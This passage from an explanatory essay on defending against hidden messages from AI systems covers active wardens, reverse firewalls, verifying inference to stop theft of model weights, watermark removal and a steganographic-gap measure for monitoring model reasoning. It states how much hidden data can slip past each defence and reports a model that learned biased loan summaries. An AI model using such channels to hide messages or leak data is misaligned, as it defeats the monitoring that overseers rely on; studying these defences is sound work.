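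Even those methods need an efficient way to tell tampering from real success. The Alignment Research Center uses a test for prime numbers to illustrate what could go wrong. Fermat's test picks a number $a$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ after division by $n$. Every prime passes for every choice of $a$, but so does $561=3\times11\times17$. Someone who knew only this test could not tell 561 from a prime, although they pass for different reasons.

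A better test does separate primes from composites like 561 that pass Fermat's test. Modulo a prime, only 1 and $-1$ square to 1. Modulo 561, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67 and its square, $2^{280}$, leaves 1, so 561 cannot be prime. Mathematicians used Fermat's test for a long time before they had efficient tests without such exceptions. An AI developer might similarly have a system that predicts good-looking outcomes but no test that separates the outcomes that are good from those that only look good.

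The Center knows of no clear example in which two different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test can determine which one did. But in its post, it estimates only about a 20% chance that a general theorem excluding such cases is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

A successful test might also fail to persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people are unlikely to accept evidence from a system's internals unless it is at least partly based on something the system did. People may need other AI systems to explain why a complicated action was harmful. If even the best explanations become too hard to follow, an AI system could do harm in full view of its operators without giving them evidence they would act on.

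## Can a defender remove hidden content without detecting it?

During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out anything in private letters that looked sensitive, such as long strings of digits. Hopper and colleagues recount that the censors often also deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random, in case these contained a hidden message.

If outputs with hidden content are indistinguishable from innocent ones, no efficient observer can tell which to block. But a defender who alters every output doesn't need to tell them apart. Cryptographers call such a defender an active warden. The drawback is that the warden alters innocent outputs too.

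### How much must the warden change?

A warden with complete freedom can always remove hidden content by replacing each document Alice sends Bob with a fresh one drawn from the same channel, which contains no information about what she wrote. But this also stops all honest communication. Hopper and colleagues therefore consider a warden who must follow rules about which documents he may substitute for which. For example, the rules might let him change at most 10% of the bits in a document. He cannot drop or reorder documents. Alice and Bob know the rules, but not which permitted changes he will make.

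The outcome depends on one number. For each document $y$, add up the probabilities of all the documents $x$ that the warden may turn into $y$. The largest such total is

$$\delta=\max_y\sum_{x\to y}\Pr_{C_h}[x]$$

where $C_h$ is again the channel's distribution after the history $h$. If $\delta=1$, there is some document that the warden may send in place of anything Alice might write, and he can block every hidden message. Hopper and colleagues prove that if $\delta$ stays below some fixed value less than 1 after every history, Alice and Bob can get hidden messages past any efficient warden who keeps to the rules. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that Alice and Bob share a program that samples the channel.

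In this scheme, Alice and Bob use their shared key to generate the same two ordinary documents, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Alice sends the one that matches her bit. Bob then checks which of the two the warden was permitted to replace with the document he received. He can decode the wrong bit only if the received document is also a permitted substitute for the one Alice didn't send. The warden has never seen that unsent document, so this happens with probability at most $\delta$. If Alice repeats the bit with $n$ fresh pairs, this bound falls to $\delta^n$.

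The most Alice can reliably hide is about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits per document. Suppose each document is a string of ten bits and all 1,024 strings are equally likely:

| Bits the warden may change | $\delta$ | Upper limit on hidden bits per document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Light editing therefore slows hidden communication but does not stop it. A warden who may change 30% of the bits still leaves Alice a quarter of her original capacity.

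### Re-randomising what a program sends

A warden has more freedom to modify encrypted messages, because many different encrypted versions mean the same thing to the recipient. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) used this in a defence they called a reverse firewall, a machine that sits between a user's computer and the outside world and may modify the messages that pass through it. It is meant to protect users if someone has tampered with their computers.

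ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key system, shows how this can work. The recipient publishes two numbers, $g$ and $h$. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender's computer picks a random number $r$ and sends the pair $(g^r,\;m\,h^r)$, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. A tampered computer could choose $r$ so that the pair leaks a bit of the user's secrets to an eavesdropper. The firewall picks its own random number $s$ and multiplies the two parts by $g^s$ and $h^s$, which gives

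$$(g^{r+s},\;m\,h^{r+s})$$

The recipient still decrypts this to $m$. Because $s$ is uniformly random, $r+s$ is too, however the computer chose $r$. The firewall removes any leak without access to the message or any secret key, and without detecting whether there was a leak.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any protocol into one with a firewall that stops a tampered machine from leaking information to an eavesdropper. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, note that work on such firewalls typically assumes that the tampered device still does its official job correctly. In the ElGamal example, a computer that replaced $m$ with a different message would break this assumption, and the firewall would pass on the replacement.

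Russell and colleagues point out that the firewall also needs a source of random numbers that the attacker doesn't control, and that the messages must have a structure that allows re-randomising. An essay has no such structure, because no simple operation turns it into a random choice among all essays that would serve equally well. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to draw its tokens with trustworthy random numbers, but this doesn't remove any message the model has put into the probabilities.

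### Mixing two sources of randomness

Russell and colleagues found a way to do without a trusted source of random numbers. Simply passing a suspect random-number generator's output through a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably, is not enough. The generator can compute the hash too, and keep drawing numbers until the hash begins with the bit it is meant to leak.

Their design runs two generators in isolation from each other and hashes their two numbers together. Either generator can still try any number of candidates, but without the other's output it can't work out which would give the desired hash. This works even if an attacker supplied both generators and gave them the same backdoor. But the isolation has to be thorough, because two generators that shared a secret key and a synchronised counter could predict each other's numbers and jointly steer the hash.

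With this method, Russell and colleagues can protect any public-key scheme that encrypts single bits securely, even if the attacker wrote every component. An offline watchdog has to test the components, and the user's computer has to run them separately and combine the results correctly. Longer messages could contain a secret trigger, so to encrypt them the computer also needs a trusted way to add two strings of bits. The proof treats the hash function as truly random.

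The same idea could help with a language model's seeds, since the choice of seed can carry a message. An operator and an outside auditor could each supply a random number without seeing the other's, and a trusted program could hash the two to make the seed. Neither party could then steer the result alone.

### Allowing only one correct output

A defender can also remove the sender's choice of how to encode a message. Encryption schemes with unique ciphertexts do this for two parties who share a key, but the approach doesn't work for public-key encryption. If each message had only one ciphertext, anyone could encrypt "yes" and "no" with the public key and see which matched an intercepted message. Generating keys also requires randomness, so some part of the system still has to make random choices.

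A language model's prompt and seed together should determine its answer, and Rinberg and colleagues base their defence against the theft of model weights on this. A log that nobody can alter unnoticed records every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server recomputes a random selection of the answers. The selection has to be unpredictable, because otherwise an attacker who had tampered with the server that generates the answers could hide data only in those that wouldn't be checked. Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because a model normally generates one token at a time, while the verifier already has the whole answer and can process every position in a single pass.

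Rounding differences between computers leave some room for hidden data. In their experiments, the correct token was uncertain at about 2% of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of these positions, the server can hide at most

$$0.02\times\log_2 2=0.02\ \text{bits per token}$$

A 500-token answer could then carry about 10 hidden bits, compared with about 8,300 if the server could choose any token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

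This calculation is a simplification. To measure the capacity, Rinberg and colleagues ran four open-weight models on 500 prompts and worked out how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position. This gives an upper limit for every possible attack. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, the limit was under 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send if it filled all outgoing traffic with stolen data. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. An attacker who kept the text looking ordinary would have much less capacity to begin with, so the reduction would be smaller.

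Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the method classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, the rule raised false alarms in nearly every honest run. It never detected an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only tokens the model ranked highly.

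The paper's own method of combining evidence caught this attacker. But on the 30-billion-parameter model, it missed an attacker who knew the seed and leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 128-bit key would leak in about 4,200 tokens.

Verification can also remove hidden data as well as detect it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that an operator could hold back each answer until the verifier has checked it, and regenerate it if it fails. They also suggest settling near-ties between tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would bring the system closer to having a single correct output. Both measures protect against a tampered server, but not against a model whose weights favour answers with hidden messages.

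### Rewriting text until nothing is left

A defender who distrusts the model itself has to change the text, but a paraphrase that preserves the meaning may not remove the hidden content. If a travel assistant picks one of eight equally good restaurants to recommend, its choice can carry three hidden bits, which survive any rewording that keeps the restaurant's name.

The strongest theoretical result in the defender's favour comes from research on watermarks. According to *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), anyone who meets two conditions can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the text, even without knowing the key or the watermarking method. The paper treats the person removing the watermark as the attacker, such as a student passing off a model's essay as their own, but the same result helps a defender who is trying to destroy hidden messages.

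The first condition is an efficient way to test an answer's quality, meaning how well it responds to the prompt. The second is a way to make small random changes, such as replacing a few words, that have a reasonable chance of preserving that quality. Repeating these changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other reasonably fast.

The remover makes a random change to the text and keeps it only if the new text is at least as good as the original. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the text barely depends on where the walk began, so it contains almost no information about the watermark.

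For example, suppose a text has 200 places where either of two words would do equally well. At each step, the remover picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose its word. After the remover has picked every place at least once, which takes about 1,200 steps on average, the words in those places do not depend on the original choices. This erases any message hidden in those choices, whatever code the sender used.

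A defender would need to change the procedure by fixing the required quality in advance. If the required quality depends on the original text, a sender could signal something by writing a better or a worse answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on three watermarks in text from a seven-billion-parameter language model, using a smaller model to replace short passages. The detector measures how many standard deviations a text's score lies above that of unmarked text. The procedure lowered this measure, on average, from 6.2 to 1.6 for one watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for another and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. GPT-4 compared the rewritten texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores favour the original, and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09.

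They also describe a thought experiment in which the model has no freedom to hide anything. If a question has $N$ good answers, the prompt could add a condition on the answer's hash that only about one answer in $N$ satisfies. With a cryptographic hash, the model would have to try about $N$ answers to find that one, which is infeasible for an essay. A milder condition that one answer in 1,000 satisfies would remove about ten bits of freedom and require about 1,000 drafts.

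### Why some watermarks survive editing

Pseudorandom codes give watermarks that survive random changes to any fixed fraction of the bits below one half. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark weak if it withstands a specified class of edits, such as these random changes, and strong if it withstands every efficient attempt at removal that preserves quality. Their result rules out only strong watermarks, so it is consistent with the result on pseudorandom codes.

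In the text with 200 word choices, about half the words differ from the original by the end of the random walk, because each coin toss picks the other word half the time. The guarantee for pseudorandom codes ends when half the words have changed. If the text is long enough, such a code could withstand a remover who stopped after changing 30% of the words.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024), which proposes a watermark for AI-generated images, includes a related proof that no watermark can be undetectable, perfectly robust and reliable all at once. If a watermark is undetectable, no efficient program without the keys can tell images marked with one key from images marked with another, so the two kinds must be equally good. Someone could therefore replace an image with one marked under a different key without losing quality. A perfectly robust detector would have to accept the replacement as carrying the original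 mark, even though it is unrelated to the original key, so the detector would not be reliable.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the two conditions hold in practice. To see whether the random walk removes all traces of its starting point, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the edited text came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, with stronger models used for the hardest cases. Their best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a standard measure of agreement with human judgements.

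They suggest that the walk might fail to reach every good answer because the small edits leading from one to another may pass through bad ones. For example, gradually turning a good story that resembles *Star Wars* into one that resembles *The Lord of the Rings* would probably produce a muddle of both along the way, which a strict quality test would reject.

Across three watermarks and seven ways of editing, the procedure removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, or about 10% counting only the cases in which human reviewers thought the quality had survived. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks in 75% of cases, or 49% after the human review, while replacing single words never removed a different one.

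Some details favour the defender. An edited story may keep recognisable characters even if its wording no longer carries a message, so the test of origins doesn't show that hidden content survived. The defender may also accept slightly worse text, which a cheating student would not. But a student needs to succeed only once, while a defender who removed a quarter of hidden messages would have achieved little.

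Even imperfect rewriting forces the sender to use methods that hide less data per word. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the most efficient robust watermarks carry about one bit for every 128 bits of entropy in the text, while methods that need the text to arrive unaltered can use nearly all of the entropy. At one bit of entropy per word, sending a 128-bit key would take about 16,000 words instead of 128. In theory, Christ and Gunn's codes need only a fixed number of words per hidden bit, but they perform poorly at practical sizes.

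### Measuring how much a message helps its reader

A defender who rewrites text also needs to know whether the rewriting worked. The usual test for hidden messages compares suspect text with innocent text, but this is difficult for the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which reasoning contains hidden content. Normal reasoning also differs from model to model.

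The steganographic gap, which *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proposes, avoids this problem because it compares two readers instead of two kinds of text: a receiver who can decode any hidden content and a sentinel of similar ability who can't. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the amounts by which the text improves their scores on a task, the gap as a fraction of the receiver's improvement is

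$$1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

The fraction is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

Current language models show only early signs of an ability to hide messages, so the experiments simulate it. In one, models had to track a coin through a series of flips, and some learned to use code words for heads and tails in their reasoning. The reasoning of a model with four code words raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and raised the accuracy of a sentinel that had learned two code words by 37 points, which gives a gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned none.

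Because the measure depends on what readers do with the text, it can reveal a message even if the text is statistically identical to innocent text. But it only finds information relevant to the chosen task. In another experiment, a simple cipher scrambled words but left numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the mathematical problem, and large when the task was to find out whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. Using a sentinel much weaker than the receiver can also make the result misleading, because the sentinel may benefit more from the plain content of the text, producing a negative gap.

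To use this method, a defender must be able to show the same text to both readers, observe what they do without risking real harm, and see the effect before the test ends. These conditions usually hold when a model writes reasoning for its own use, since the same model can serve as the intended reader. They fail if the intended reader is an outside accomplice, or if the hidden content has no effect until much later.

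Anthropic tests for hidden content by paraphrasing a model's reasoning, training one copy of a simpler model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases, and comparing how well the copies perform. If the copy trained on the originals does better, the reasoning may have contained hidden content. Either result is hard to interpret, because a paraphrase can preserve hidden content or accidentally remove a legitimate step.

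The gap can also guide the rewriting. In the coin experiment, the researchers trained a small model to paraphrase the reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it if the receiver's answer changed. The model almost closed the gap by stating the hidden content openly, which made the reasoning more useful to the sentinel. Unlike deleting the hidden content, this preserves information that the model needs for its task. It would not work against a message hidden with a pseudorandom function and a secret key, because a paraphraser that could translate such a message would also be an efficient procedure for detecting it. Without the key, a defender can only destroy the message.

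### When the plain content is harmful

In another experiment in the same paper, a model learned to discriminate without a secret code. It was trained to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The training also penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. Its decisions matched the biased data about 90% of the time. Any competent reader can recognise the difference in tone, so the summaries had no hidden content. A paraphrase that kept the tone would have kept the discrimination too. A defender could instruct the paraphraser to use a neutral tone, but only after realising that the tone was the problem.

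More generally, if the rewriter's quality test could recognise a harmful answer, a monitor could run the same test and block the answer. If the test can't recognise it, a faithful rewriter will preserve the harm along with the rest of the answer's substance. A random walk long enough to replace that substance might remove the harm by chance, but it would also discard whatever the defender wanted from the model.

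The controller in the chemical plant can cause a flood without a hidden message. If tank A is already full, the instruction "fill tank A" will make it overflow, even if a rewriter changes the wording to "pump the liquid into tank A".
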